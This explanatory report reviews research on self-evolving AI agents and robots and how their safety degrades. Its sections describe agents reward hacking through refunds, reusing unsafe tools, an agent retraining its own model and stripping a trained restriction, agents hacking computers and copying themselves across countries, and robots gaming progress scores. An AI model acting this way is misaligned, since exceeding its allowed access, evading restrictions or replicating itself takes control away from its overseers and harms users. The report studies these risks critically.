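Every ten rounds, the researchers tested the agent on ten separate requests. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much less safe. The logs showed that shortly before, the agent had given a refund in response to an unreasonable request and received a high rating. From this it adopted the rule that refunds lead to high ratings.

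A single refund can have such an effect because the agent compares success rates. Suppose explanations have satisfied 14 customers out of 20, or 70%, and refunds two out of three, or 67%. One more satisfied customer raises the refund rate to three out of four, or 75%, which puts refunds first. The agent then offers them more often, and because customers like getting money back, the rate rises further. Explanations get few chances to catch up. The ratings don't include what refunds cost the shop, just as the warehouse company's count of boxes didn't include the distance between robots and people.

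The experiment covered only one shop and ten test requests, so each answer moved the result by ten percentage points. Shao and colleagues therefore also wrote 40 cases by hand, set in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. In each, the agent saw three past successes and three past failures before it handled a new request. Across seven leading models, the agents acted against the interests of the user or the company in 71.8% of cases on average, but never did so when they hadn't seen the past successes and failures. In one medical case, Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro responded to a person who had been shot with reassurance and a suggestion to breathe deeply, because reassurance had worked well before.

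More capable models were not reliably safer. Gemini-2.5-Pro did worst of the seven, while OpenAI's GPT-5 did best. The researchers wrote the records to be misleading, and the customer-service prompt defined success as a satisfaction score of at least 90. The 71.8% therefore measures how readily models follow a misleading record, not how often an agent would build up such a record by itself.

### Tools that agents make or download

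An agent can write a small program for one job and keep it for later ones. Shao and colleagues tested this with 25 pairs of tasks. In one pair, the agent first had to unpack an ordinary archive into a folder. It then had to unpack another archive, which might contain a file set to land elsewhere on the computer. If the agent reused its first program without a check, that file could overwrite something important.

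Agents based on eight leading models behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks on average, with rates from 56% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 76% for OpenAI's GPT-4o. In about half of these failures, the stored tool was flawed. In the other half, the tool was sound but the agent skipped a check it should have made before using it.

With only 25 pairs, each model's figure has a margin of error of nearly 20 points either way, so the ranking of the models means little. The results also include no comparison with agents that write new code every time. Language models often write insecure code anyway, so it's unclear how much storing tools adds to the problem. But storage does let one mistake recur where it matters more. One agent wrote a tool that removed names and phone numbers from customer records. It later used the tool on medical records and left in the ages and postal codes, which can be enough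 to identify a patient.

Agents can also download tools that other people have written. Shao and colleagues made 371 test samples by hiding malicious code in copies of eight popular software projects, then asked agents to turn each sample into a tool. The best of six models refused 27 samples, and the two worst refused one each. The danger here came from an attacker rather than from any deterioration in the agents, so this failure differs from the loss of refusals.

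When the researchers told two of the models to assess each project's safety first and reject unsafe ones, both refused nearly 69% of the projects. The models may have been able to recognise much of the hidden code once told to check for it. The instruction may instead have made them refuse more projects of every kind, which a test with harmless projects would reveal.

### Three attempts at every answer

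The fourth pathway is the workflow, the order in which an agent's steps run. A program called AFlow improves workflows by trying variations and keeping those that score best on programming exercises. Shao and colleagues started AFlow with a single step, in which a Qwen2.5 model wrote an answer. In the best workflow after 20 rounds of changes, the model made three separate attempts and the next step selected among them.

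On the 160 requests for malicious software, refusals fell from 58 to nine and successful malicious programs rose from 87 to 133, even though this method is a sensible way to get better code and doesn't look dangerous. Shao and colleagues found that the selecting step tended to select more detailed answers, which were sometimes more harmful.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Let r be the chance that a single attempt ends in a refusal, and suppose the selecting step prefers any program to a refusal. The whole system then refuses only if all three attempts do. If the attempts are independent, the chance of that is

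r³ = 0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

The actual rate was 5.6%. The close match is probably partly luck, because a model that refuses a request once is likely to refuse it again. Still, the calculation shows how refusals can almost disappear from a system whose underlying model hasn't changed. Testing only the model would therefore show it to be as safe as before.

### How much the remedies recovered

Shao and colleagues tried a simple remedy for most of these problems. For memory, they told the agent to treat its stored experiences as references and to decide independently. For the workflow, they added an instruction to the selection step to pay attention to safety.

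| Test | Before self-change | After | After with the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming agent with memory: harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Hand-written cases with memory: unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
| Workflow with three attempts: harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |

In each case the remedy recovered only about a quarter of what the agent had lost. Retraining did little better for the self-trained models. A short round of safety training raised one model's share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. For tools that agents write themselves, the researchers proposed automatically scanning each new tool and checking it again whenever an agent reuses it, but they didn't test either step.

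These remedies were deliberately light, mostly a sentence or two added to a prompt, so their weak results don't mean that stronger ones would fail. But the results suggest that telling an agent to be careful isn't enough to restore its old behaviour.

### Tracing failures to a particular update

*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), by other researchers, also reports a loss of safety in agents that stored lessons from browsing the web or from household tasks. The household tasks were all harmless.

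In *SEABench*, Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) criticise Shao and colleagues for using a before-and-after comparison, which cannot show which change caused a failure or whether the failure was due to chance. To try to address this, they compared a personal assistant that could change itself with a twin that never did. The assistant had access to 89 files about a fictional person, covering email, health, money and travel, and worked through 48 sequences of ten tasks. In each sequence, it could rewrite its instructions, memory procedures or tools during the first five tasks, but not during the last five, which tested safety.

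The early tasks contained no harmful instructions, only ordinary pressure to be faster or more thorough. In one example, feedback on an early task led the assistant to adopt a rule that worked well there. In a later task, the same rule led it to disclose access information that the task didn't require, while its twin kept the information private. Das and colleagues tested three recent models. The self-changing assistants completed more tasks than their twins in all but one comparison, but in every comparison the researchers found safety failures that they attributed to the assistants' own updates.

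The twins stayed safe, but the method partly guarantees that result. An automatic procedure revised each safety test up to five times, looking for a version that the self-changing assistant failed and the twin passed. Suppose that both fail a given test 20% of the time, purely by chance. In any one trial, there is a 16% chance that only the self-changing assistant fails:

0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 16%

Over five independent trials, the chance of seeing this at least once is 1 − 0.84⁵, or about 58%. Das and colleagues were aware of the problem and had a language model judge whether each failure could be traced to an earlier update, so their evidence depends on how accurate those judgments are. The study provides good evidence that harmless-looking feedback can lead to later failures, but little evidence of how often this happens in normal use.

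It also found that the self-changing assistants reasoned differently about safety in the text they wrote before acting, and that a monitor reading this text could catch unsafe behaviour with few false alarms. The monitor works only as long as the written reasoning reflects what the agent is about to do.

### Systems built to improve themselves

Most of these studies used self-change as a means of doing some other job better, but a few research groups have made self-improvement the main purpose. Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues describe one such system in *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025). The original Gödel machine was a theoretical program that would rewrite its own code once it had proved the change was an improvement. Zhang and colleagues' system tries out changes and selects among them instead of requiring proof.

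Their system starts with a single programming agent. In each round, it picks one or more agents from an archive as parents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a new agent. The system tests the new agents and adds them to the archive if they run and can still edit code. It keeps weaker agents as well as the best performer, because a mediocre version may lead to a much better one later. In Avida, too, some populations reached a complex ability through mutations that first made the programs worse.

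This process meets Lewontin's three conditions for evolution by natural selection, since the agents vary, inherit most of their code and leave different numbers of descendants. It still counts as breeding in Müller and colleagues' sense, because the designers set the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive, and the agents can't edit those rules. But entry to the archive depends on whether an agent can still modify itself. Neither condition for entry concerns safety, so a variant that no longer refused harmful requests would get in as easily as any other.

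A later system makes more of the process editable. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, researchers at Meta and several universities combined a part that solves tasks and a part that rewrites the program, including itself, in one program. In the notation of the two loops, the system can change some of the settings θ that govern how it changes. The system still has the archive.

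The hyperagents raised their score on Polyglot, a programming benchmark, from 0.084 to 0.267, about level with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The two systems differed more outside programming, where the Darwin Gödel Machine scored close to zero unless people adjusted it by hand. Hyperagents learned to predict whether a conference would accept a scientific paper, and their score rose from zero to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for an established system that doesn't change.

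The agents also learned to write reward functions for a four-legged robot that has so far existed only in a physics simulation, and their score rose from 0.060 to 0.372. A reward function is the formula that scores a robot's attempts while it learns, so it largely determines what the robot ends up doing. Karl Sims's simulated creatures fell over because he had written a poor one. An agent that writes reward functions influences how a robot moves without controlling it directly, and these agents could also rewrite the way they improved.

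*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes its agent as embodied, although the agent's body is a character in a video game. The work began with Google's Gemini model playing Pokémon. People watched it play and repeatedly improved its harness, and with their help it became the first AI system to finish several of the games, one of them without losing a battle. In the hardest parts, the agent began to revise its own strategy through its notes.

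Continual Harness automates the work those people did. In a separate call, a model rereads the record of play and rewrites the agent's prompt, memories, skills and helper agents while the game continues. This fits the description of the agent that Rana and Singh cite as learning without resets. Like a robot, the agent sees only part of its surroundings and is still affected by its earlier mistakes, but those mistakes have no effect outside the game.

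In a later post, also titled *Continual Harness*, Karten reports a test on 25 small games from the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. Saved skills accounted for 62% of the agent's actions. Reusing a tested routine saves a lot of exploration, but a flawed routine could affect much of what the agent does. Karten says the next step is stricter checks on the evidence behind each revision.

**Direct changes to a model.** None of these three systems changes its underlying model. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes how researchers at the University of Illinois and five other American universities tried to let a model edit its own parameters directly, without training. They gave the 27-billion-parameter model a set of practice math problems and let it test edits on itself up to 20 times per session.

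In eight sessions, the model submitted three edits and withdrew five. The best edit raised its accuracy on new problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, and the smallest gain, half a point, could have been chance. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or broke themselves. Every session started from the original model, so the improvements did not build on one another the way they would in a lineage. The preprint has had no peer review or independent replication. Its authors recommend that a person approve every model that has modified itself.

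### Whether the signal stays reliable

Each of these systems needs a signal that separates good changes from bad ones. *Agentic Evolution*, a survey of roughly 300 papers by Microsoft's Sico Team, examines whether that signal stays reliable as a system evolves. Its reliability depends mostly on where it comes from. Agents that evolve without people get their best results when they have an independent and exact check, such as running a program to see if it gives the right output. When agents judge themselves or rely on a rough substitute for what people want, the gains shrink, and repeated rounds can make the agents worse.

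*Survival is the Only Reward* gives a reason for this. A model that generates its own training data can't tell useful data from harmful data by internal checks alone, because consistent statements can still be false. The paper instead lets the environment determine what survives. Its agents learned clever tactics that way, such as failing on purpose to obtain informative error messages. However, a change's survival doesn't show that people would welcome it.

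Physical work seldom offers an exact check of everything that matters. A scale can confirm that a box is on the pallet, but no simple measurement shows whether the robot was considerate to the people nearby. According to the survey, reliable evolution in such cases appears to depend on human judgement, which is scarce and slow. The Sico Team also reviewed nearly 100 studies from education, psychology and economics, and found that ordinary use of AI can weaken people's ability to evaluate things independently, often without their noticing. The effect depends on the task and on how people use the system. In the breeder scenario, the breeder's judgement may therefore decline while the breeding goes on.

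Even automatic checks are less accurate than they seem. *Beyond Endpoint Performance* (2026) tested agents that had to validate each update before adopting it. These safeguards cut harmful updates from 12.4% to 6.2%, but they also caused the agents to miss 16.5% of improvements, up from none. Verdicts at the time of the update agreed with later tests on new tasks only about 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss. The safeguards therefore helped mainly by making the agents more cautious rather than by improving their judgment.

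In this study, a harmful update was one that made the agent perform worse, whether or not it made the agent less safe. At a rate of 6.2%, a robot that updated itself every night would still have about two harmful updates a month. A few agents accounted for most of the lasting losses in performance, so the average could rise while some agents got much worse. A company that checked only its fleet's average would miss those agents.

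### An agent that replaced its own model

Irregular, an AI security lab, found that an ordinary programming agent may change itself without being told to, unlike the agents in the experiments so far, which researchers built for that purpose. In the test, described in TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, an agent based on a Qwen model maintained an application that translated plain English into an invented query language. The researchers told the agent that users were getting wrong answers, asked it to fix this, and gave it full control of the computer.

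The agent trained a new version of the model behind the application and put it into service, although it could have changed the application's code instead. The agent ran on the same model, so it had replaced its own model. Irregular calls this "agentic self-modification".

The test gives no reason to think that the agent wanted to alter itself, though the term could suggest it. Retraining was a reasonable way to fix wrong answers, and the agent's own model changed because the application happened to use the same one. The agent's intent may matter little for safety, because an inspector who had approved the old model would know equally little about the new one in either case. A developer could prevent this outcome by running the agent and the application on separate models, or by denying the agent permission to replace models.

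Irregular had hidden six invented pieces of private information in the training data, and the new model could reproduce three of them, including a home address. In another test, the researchers trained the model to refuse any question about certain fictional competitors, then told the agent that the application was refusing too many questions. The agent wrote a program that generated training examples containing the competitors' names and trained the model on them, which removed the restriction. The model would not have produced those examples if asked directly.

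In this second test, a person had asked the agent for fewer refusals, so it did roughly what it was told. A company could still lose an important restriction this way if the person asking doesn't know why the developer put it there. So a restriction trained into a model is weak protection when the agent can retrain that model. These tests were staged in a secure environment, and they don't show how often agents choose to retrain a model when simpler repairs are available.

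### Agents that copy themselves

Müller and colleagues rely on two preprints about self-copying in their reply to Boudry. They say the first, by Pan and colleagues in 2025, shows self-replication without explicit prompting. The second, from 2026, reports that agents copied themselves by exploiting weaknesses in other computers.

The second result appears to come from Palisade Research, a security laboratory whose work The Decoder covers in *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The success rate of leading models rose from 6% to 81% within a year. In one run, an agent left working copies of itself in four countries. Palisade attributes the rise to general progress in programming and hacking, so self-copying can arise without developers aiming for it.

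Müller and colleagues call this copying "unauthorized". The agents had not been given access to the computers they entered, but the researchers had told them which computers to attack. Those computers also had weak defences. Outside the experiment, an agent would need to find vulnerable machines powerful enough to run it. Palisade says strong defences would stop most attempts immediately, though it expects the obstacles to shrink.

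Palisade also built a simulator that extends its measurements to an unlimited supply of such computers. In the simulation, one model produced 13,000 copies in 12 hours, doubling about every 53 minutes. Palisade presents this as an upper limit, not a forecast. In practice, the copies would run out of suitable machines, and the machines' owners would respond.

As with the Molecubes robots, copying alone is not evolution. Some of the tested models, including Claude and GPT, could not access their own parameters, so the researchers had them install a freely available Qwen model instead. The "offspring" therefore inherited nothing from the model that made it. For a lineage to evolve, agents would have to pass on changes they had made to themselves. These experiments have demonstrated self-change and self-copying, but in separate systems.

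### Short runs without physical consequences

The experiments on self-change were all brief compared with the working life of a robot. SE-Agent went through three rounds of learning, AFlow through 20 and the customer-service agent through 100. Shao and colleagues found that self-training reduced safety gradually, so a short test might have revealed the decline. But the customer-service agent seemed fine for 50 rounds before it declined suddenly, and a test that ended at round 50 would have missed the problem. Longer runs could bring more sudden failures of this kind, or agents could unlearn bad habits after receiving complaints, but 100 rounds are too few to tell which.

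The settings were also artificial. Language models played the customers and often judged the results, and the refunds involved no real money.

None of the harm in these tests was physical, and none of the tests could include body drift. Li and colleagues' survey of the safety of agents with bodies also discusses misevolution, but its discussion of the four pathways relies on the same software study by Shao and colleagues. The household tests in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* are closer to a robot's work, but the household is simulated.

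Some of the findings are still likely to apply to robots. If a robot's language-model planner keeps a record of what worked, it can learn a bad shortcut, as the customer-service agent did. A planner that makes several plans and picks the most complete one could refuse less often, as the three-attempt workflow did. But the movement network was trained to imitate demonstrations and may never have learned to refuse anything. Its safety therefore depends on things like how hard it grips and how early it slows down, and a benchmark that counts refused requests cannot detect changes in these.

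## Experiments with robots run by AI models

To judge whether a robot is safe, researchers have to watch how it moves as well as count its refusals. Most experiments so far have measured only whether the robot finishes its task. They show fairly well what robots run by AI models can do, and some show robots improving after their original training has ended, but they provide much less evidence about whether a robot stays safe while it improves.

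### What the robots can do

Researchers usually measure a robot's ability by its success rate, the share of attempts in which it completes a task. In *Sentinel-VLA*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) compared six systems on a real robot arm that had to stack a cube, pour water and sweep up rubbish, with 50 attempts at each task. π0, a model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 46% of its attempts. Sentinel-VLA, which Li, Su and colleagues built on π0, succeeded in 60%.

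Success rates in simulation are much higher. On LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as putting tins of soup in a basket, π0 succeeds about 94% of the time. Bai, Gao and Shou (2025), in *EVOLVE-VLA*, report 95.8% for a model that keeps practising after its initial training. The simulated and real tasks differ, so the gap between 94% and 46% doesn't measure exactly how much performance drops outside simulation, but it is a good reason not to treat a simulated success rate as a forecast of real-world performance.

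Even a high success rate can mean frequent calls for help. At 1,000 lifts a day, the warehouse robot would need help about 42 times a day if it succeeded 95.8% of the time, and about 400 times a day if it succeeded 60% of the time.

Results for humanoids are similarly mixed. Nguyen and colleagues describe a 180 cm humanoid that learned tasks such as folding clothes and putting on a shoe from at most 40 demonstrations, and succeeded in 60% to 100% of attempts depending on the task. A Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, had to rearrange objects in several steps without grasping them, and completed the whole sequence in 73% of 40 trials. Another G1 crossed a 20 cm wide beam in all 20 attempts, though this is still compatible with a true failure rate of about 14%.

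Robots do worst when something goes wrong partway through a task. In a simulator that deliberately makes some of a two-armed humanoid's actions fail, the AI planners' performance dropped substantially. These systems are better at making a plan at the start than at revising it when, for example, a box slips.

Almost all these figures come from the groups that built the systems, and each group chose its own tasks and hardware. The comparisons also go out of date quickly. Physical Intelligence published π0 in 2024 and has released newer models since, so the best commercial robots may do considerably better than the arm that poured water.

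### Harmless words and dangerous movements

Developers make language models safer mainly by training them to refuse harmful requests and by filtering their text. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *From bits to atoms* that these methods don't check whether a movement is physically safe. An instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous action.

The instruction "put the blue box on the pallet" can be dangerous if a worker is kneeling behind the pallet. The danger depends on where the worker is, how heavy the box is and how fast the robot's arm swings, and a filter that checks only the instruction has none of this information.

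A robot may also refuse a dangerous job but do it when someone describes it differently. If a person asks the warehouse robot to block the fire exit, its language-model planner may well refuse. But if the person asks it to stack 40 boxes along the north wall, where the exit is, the planner may treat this as an ordinary stacking job and break it into 40 instructions, each harmless by itself. The movement network, which may never have learned to refuse anything, then carries them out one at a time.

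The movement network may also fail to detect that its action has gone wrong. According to Li, Su and colleagues, a typical model that has picked up an empty kettle will still make the pouring motion. That error is harmless, but a robot holding a full kettle could also keep pouring after the cup has fallen over.

Researchers can measure the safety of a movement directly, for example by how hard a robot pushes. Nguyen and colleagues describe GentleHumanoid, a controller that makes a humanoid's arms behave as if they contained springs. When someone pushed the arm, it gave way at about 10 newtons, roughly the weight of a kilogram of sugar. With two ordinary controllers, the arm gave way only at 24.6 and 51.1 newtons.

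GentleHumanoid's force limit can be set from 5 newtons, gentle enough to hold a balloon, to 15 newtons, strong enough to help a person stand up. This makes the robot easy to adjust and inspect. But a robot that could change the setting itself could start pushing people three times as hard without any change to its neural network or its answers to any safety question.

In a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues document how attackers can also exploit many of these weaknesses, for instance by altering what a robot sees, getting its planner to accept forbidden goals or planting false memories.

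### How a robot learns from a failure

A robot that learns after delivery needs some way to turn a dropped box into a better grip. Nguyen and colleagues divide the process into four steps:

1. **Detect the failure.** Software compares what the robot senses with what it normally senses during the task. One such monitor for humanoids raises a false alarm in only 0.5% of runs.
2. **Explain it.** A system called REFLECT combines camera images, sound and data from the robot's joints into a summary, and a language model uses the summary to work out the cause.
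3. **Turn the explanation into a correction.** The result may be a new movement, a new reward for training or new training data. A system called Phoenix, for example, converts an explanation into rough directions for the arm and then into precise motions.
4. **Learn from it.** The robot changes its policy so that the correction lasts.

Only the fourth step makes the process self-evolution.

Programmers can often tell a software agent that it has failed, for instance through a test that returns an error. A humanoid usually has to infer failure from its own sensors, and its explanation can be plausible but wrong. If the warehouse robot drops boxes because its wrist is worn, a language model given a picture of shiny cardboard may attribute the drops to the cardboard. The robot would then practise a new grip and perhaps improve slightly, but its wrist would still be worn.

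### Learning from estimated progress

Bai and colleagues had a robot learn directly from a score, without an explanation. They used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. A simulator can supply the reward because it tracks the position of every object. A robot in a warehouse has no such data, so they used a second neural network to estimate progress from camera images.

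The robot attempts the same task several times, with some randomness in its movements. The second network scores each attempt, and training makes the movements in the higher-scoring attempts more likely. Training begins with short stretches of a task and gradually extends to the whole task.

Single estimates turned out to be unreliable on long tasks. Bai and colleagues therefore saved a camera image at regular intervals and updated a running score at each one:

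v(i) = v(i−1) + (100 − v(i−1)) × c(i)/100

Here v(i) is the estimated percentage of the task completed by checkpoint i, and c(i) is the network's estimate, from −100 to 100, of the change since the previous checkpoint. If v is 40 at one checkpoint and c is 50 at the next, v rises by half of the remaining 60 points, to 70.

In simulation, the method raised average success on LIBERO from 89.2% to 95.8%. For a model that had seen only one human demonstration of each task, success rose from 43.6% to 61.3%. Another model was trained on one group of tasks and then practised a second group for which it had no demonstrations. Its success rate on the second group rose from 0% to 20.8%. Training on a single human demonstration per task gave 40.1%, about twice the rate achieved through practice.

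The scoring formula limits the effect of any single bad judgement late in a task. This is useful when judgements are noisy, but it also limits the penalty for real damage. Suppose the robot has reached 80 and then smashes the pot it was carrying. Even if the network gives the worst possible judgement, −100, the score falls only to 60. An attempt that stopped at 60 with the pot intact would earn the same reward.

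The robot also learned to pick up a pot by its body instead of its handle. Bai and colleagues reasonably describe this as a new strategy that nobody had demonstrated. In a real kitchen, the body of a pot may be hot, and people who demonstrate the task use the handle partly for reasons like this, which the score doesn't measure. A robot can lose such unstated precautions through practice without any drop in its success rate.

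The progress estimate was poor at recognising success. On a test set of 100 successes and 100 failures, it scored 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. If this is the usual F1 score, labelling every attempt a success would have scored 0.67. Learning probably still worked because the training only needs to rank attempts. But the estimate sometimes rewarded the wrong thing. It put one failed attempt at 97% progress, which the researchers describe as a form of reward hacking.

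The simulator's rules also wrongly counted a book as shelved because its coordinates were right, although it wasn't properly in the shelf. A robot that learned from those rules could have exploited that flaw instead.

Nguyen and colleagues class EVOLVE-VLA as "active", meaning that the robot initiates its own updates. That seems generous because the researchers chose the tasks and ran the training, although no person judged the individual attempts. Bai and colleagues did not measure safety after these updates, which change the robot's policy, and leave that to future work. They warn that uncontrolled behaviour early in training could damage a real robot or its surroundings.

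### Practising at the edge of its ability

Sentinel-VLA has a built-in monitor that sorts each moment into one of four states: starting, normal, new subtask or error. The robot acts without reasoning in the normal state and stops to reason in the other three. This made it faster, with an average of 13 milliseconds per action, compared with 1,528 for a model that reasons at every step.

The researchers trained the monitor on errors they created by altering successful simulated movements. They made the gripper stay open, shifted its position or sent it to the wrong object, and then added the movements needed to recover. The monitor detected 90.6% of a separate set of 1,000 real errors.

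All these errors are failures to do the task. If the robot stacked a cube perfectly but struck someone's hand on the way, nothing in the monitor's training would lead it to flag the collision as an error.

After this initial training, the robot can extend its own abilities. A program runs it in many settings and finds those where it succeeds between 20% and 80% of the time. The robot has little left to learn from easier settings, and it succeeds too rarely in harder ones to learn from them. The program keeps the successful attempts and uses them to train an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to the main network. It then blends the new adapter into the old one, giving the new one a weight of 10%.

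To limit catastrophic forgetting, Li, Su and colleagues penalise the new adapter for changing the network in the same mathematical directions as earlier adapters. They tested the real arm with and without this protection:

| Version of the robot | Stacking | Pouring | Sweeping | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No self-training | 50% | 58% | 54% | 54.0% |
| Self-training without protection | 42% | 48% | 46% | 44.7% |
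| Self-training with protection | 54% | 66% | 60% | 60.0% |

Without protection, the robot got worse at all three tasks after training only on its own successes, even though nobody attacked it or gave it bad examples.

Each average comes from about 150 attempts, so the six-point gain from protected self-training could easily be due to chance. The 15-point difference between the two self-trained versions is much harder to explain by chance. The experiment is therefore better evidence that unprotected self-training is risky than that protected self-training is useful.

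The program chooses which settings to practise in, but only from a range that the researchers supply. The updates change only the adapter, so they are easier to undo than changes to the whole network. The paper reports success rates, error detection and speed, but no measure of safety after an update.

Keeping only successful attempts could teach the robot to be careless. If the arm knocks over a cup while stacking a cube, the attempt still counts as a success, and the robot learns from it, unless someone has included the cup in the definition of success. If careless attempts succeed more often than careful ones, perhaps because they are faster, the robot would gradually become more careless. The same effect brought the warehouse robots closer to people, except that here the copying happens among one robot's attempts instead of among robots.

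### Rewards that the robot generates

Reflective Self-Adaptation goes further by having the robot help write the reward it learns from. Nguyen and colleagues describe a vision-language model that explains why an attempt failed and turns the explanation into a detailed reward, which the robot then uses to practise.

If the explanation is that the gripper approached a box from too high, the new reward might give points for staying low. A robot that held its gripper near the floor and never touched the box would then collect points indefinitely.

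The designers expected this kind of exploitation and added a second way of learning, in which the robot imitates its own past attempts, but only those that succeeded and passed a quality filter. This second method does not reinforce tricks that earn points without finishing the task. But it depends on a sound definition of success, so it would not stop the robot from learning a fast and careless way of actually moving the box.

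In a system called Eureka, a language model wrote reward functions as computer code, tested them and revised them. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83% of tasks across 29 simulated environments. A related system wrote increasingly difficult obstacle courses for a simulated four-legged robot, and the skills it learned carried over to a real one.

Engineers can read such code line by line and compare versions, which they cannot do with millions of changed parameters. The reward for staying low would probably look suspicious to an experienced engineer. But someone has to read the code to notice such problems, and a robot that revises its rewards every night would produce a lot of it.

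Other groups use no outside judge. The method in *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) uses the robot model's own confidence to guide its learning during deployment. This is convenient because confidence is always available, but as with self-judging software agents, training on misplaced confidence may strengthen a mistake.

In *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues criticize existing methods for needing separate training phases, human intervention or controlled data collection. These requirements make it harder for a robot to adapt to changing conditions, but they also give people a chance to notice that something has gone wrong.

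Physical Intelligence, a company working on the same problem, released π*0.6 in November 2025. This successor to π0 learns from a robot's own experience. Bai and colleagues, who developed their system at about the same time, say the two projects share a motivation. The company calls its method Recap, and the full name includes "corrections" as well as "experience", which suggests that the robot doesn't learn entirely on its own.

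### Learning on real machines

EVOLVE-VLA made its mistakes in a simulator, but several robots have learned on real hardware. In the DayDreamer project, a four-legged robot learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour, without a simulator or anyone to put it back on its feet. Researchers then began pushing it, and within ten minutes it learned to withstand light pushes and get back up after hard ones.

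The robot learned so quickly because it built a world model, a neural network that predicts the result of each action. This let it practise many imagined steps for every real one.

Nguyen and colleagues compare several ways of protecting the robot and its surroundings while it learns:

| System | What the robot learned | What limited the danger |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | Dexterous work with robot arms | A person corrected it during training |
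| ResFiT | Passing an object between two humanoid hands | The main network stayed frozen, and the robot learned only small corrections |
| Robot-Trains-Robot | Movements of a humanoid | A robot arm physically supported the humanoid |
| TTT-Parkour | Crossing difficult ground | The robot scanned the ground and practised in a simulated copy |

In HIL-SERL, robots that received human corrections during training reached 100% success within one to two and a half hours, and by the end they no longer needed help. Success was only 49% without the corrections, even when the researchers supplied ten times as many demonstrations. Human judgement during learning can therefore improve performance as well as safety, at least for tasks that a person can watch for two hours.

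These protections mostly apply while a robot is learning. A robot arm that catches a falling humanoid prevents damage during training, but it doesn't show how the humanoid will behave next to a person without the arm.

Most of the systems in this literature still change only when people change them. Nguyen and colleagues list 32 representative methods and mark whether the robot or someone outside it triggers each update. Eighteen depend on outside data or control. In only four does the robot both start its own updates and learn during operation. One of those four, EVOLVE-VLA, has run only in simulation.

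**Learning about a changing body.** Another of the four is a legged robot with 12 joints that learned a model of its own movements from a single camera on its body. It could detect a damaged part by comparing the model's predictions with the camera images, and then adjust its behaviour. This is direct evidence that a robot can deal with some body drift by itself. But a broken leg is a large, sudden change, and the wear on a gripper pad over a year may be harder to detect.

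SplitAdapter, a controller for humanoid robots, adjusts to changes in load by estimating the load's weight separately from other changes in the robot's dynamics, such as those from its joints. With a 6 kg load, heavier than any in its training, the robot completed 93.3% of its tasks. A version that estimated the two together completed 60%, apparently because it often mistook one kind of change for the other.

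SplitAdapter does this without changing its main network. Nguyen and colleagues see a trend toward putting new learning into small modules, stored settings or readable code and leaving the main network unchanged. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to undo an update, because engineers can test and remove a small module fairly easily. However, a small module can still cause a large movement.

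### What the tests leave out

Benchmarks for robots mostly test a finished machine. Nguyen and colleagues list nine groups of benchmarks, simulators and data sets for humanoid learning, and only one of them, LIBERO, was designed for robots that keep learning. It tests what a robot retains as it learns a sequence of tasks. But it is a simulation, and the robot's body stays the same.

Some researchers think the most important gap in the field is the lack of a benchmark for self-evolving humanoids, whose bodies and surroundings both change. They think building this benchmark is mainly an engineering task, because most of the components already exist. One simulator can turn a phone scan of a real building into a test environment, and another has automatically generated more than 100,000 test scenarios.

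Simulation may not fully capture how a robot's body wears out. A simulator can easily make a joint 10% weaker, but real joints also become loose, sticky and unpredictable. A benchmark that left out these changes would mainly test the kinds of wear its designers had thought of.

The other gap concerns skills that a robot must not lose, such as stopping when a child walks in front of it. Several systems now forget very little, but the results cover tasks such as moving objects and do not show whether a robot keeps such safety skills. One system learned ten manipulation tasks in sequence with an average success rate of 84% and no measurable forgetting. Another learned 18 skills and showed 16% forgetting, compared with about 21% for the best alternative.

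Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that protects such skills, so they want a rule that no update may make a protected set of skills worse. A rule against all forgetting would be a mistake, because a robot with a new gripper should forget how hard the old one had to squeeze. Someone therefore has to decide which skills to protect, and any skill that person overlooks could still get worse with an update.

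The Sentinel-VLA experiment comes closest to measuring misevolution in a physical robot. A real robot arm trained on its own experience, and the unprotected version lost ability, which nobody intended. But the researchers tested how often it stacked cubes and poured water, not whether it became more dangerous, and a robot's skill and safety can change independently. EVOLVE-VLA showed reward hacking, but in simulation and also without a safety test. Nguyen and colleagues' discussion of misevolution relies mainly on the software study by Shao and colleagues.

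A physical robot that changes itself could plausibly become less safe, but these experiments do not demonstrate this. The software results and the unprotected arm both make it more likely. No one knows how large the effect would be, or whether the robot would push harder, brake later or become less safe in some other way.

A direct test could use existing technology. Researchers could take two identical robot arms, let one train itself on ordinary tasks and leave the other unchanged. They would then put a padded dummy with force sensors in the workspace and record how close each arm came to it and how hard each arm hit it. The unchanged arm would show how much of any difference came from chance or wear.

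The researchers would need more attempts than robot experiments usually include. An arm that hits the dummy dangerously in 2% of attempts has a 36% chance of completing 50 attempts without a dangerous hit. To have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 1% to 5%, they would need about 285 attempts with each arm. At two minutes per attempt, that would take nine and a half hours per arm, which a small laboratory could manage after a handful of updates.

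## What deployed agents have done so far

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly attacked real computer systems that nobody had meant them to attack, and some of the attacks caused damage. None of the incidents involved a robot. Most of the agents were still in testing or training, often with safeguards switched off, so the incidents are a poor guide to how often released products misbehave.

Rana and Singh want any assessment of evolvable AI to check at least five properties, which help to distinguish agents that evolve from agents that only act:

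- **New instances.** Can the system start or copy agents by itself?
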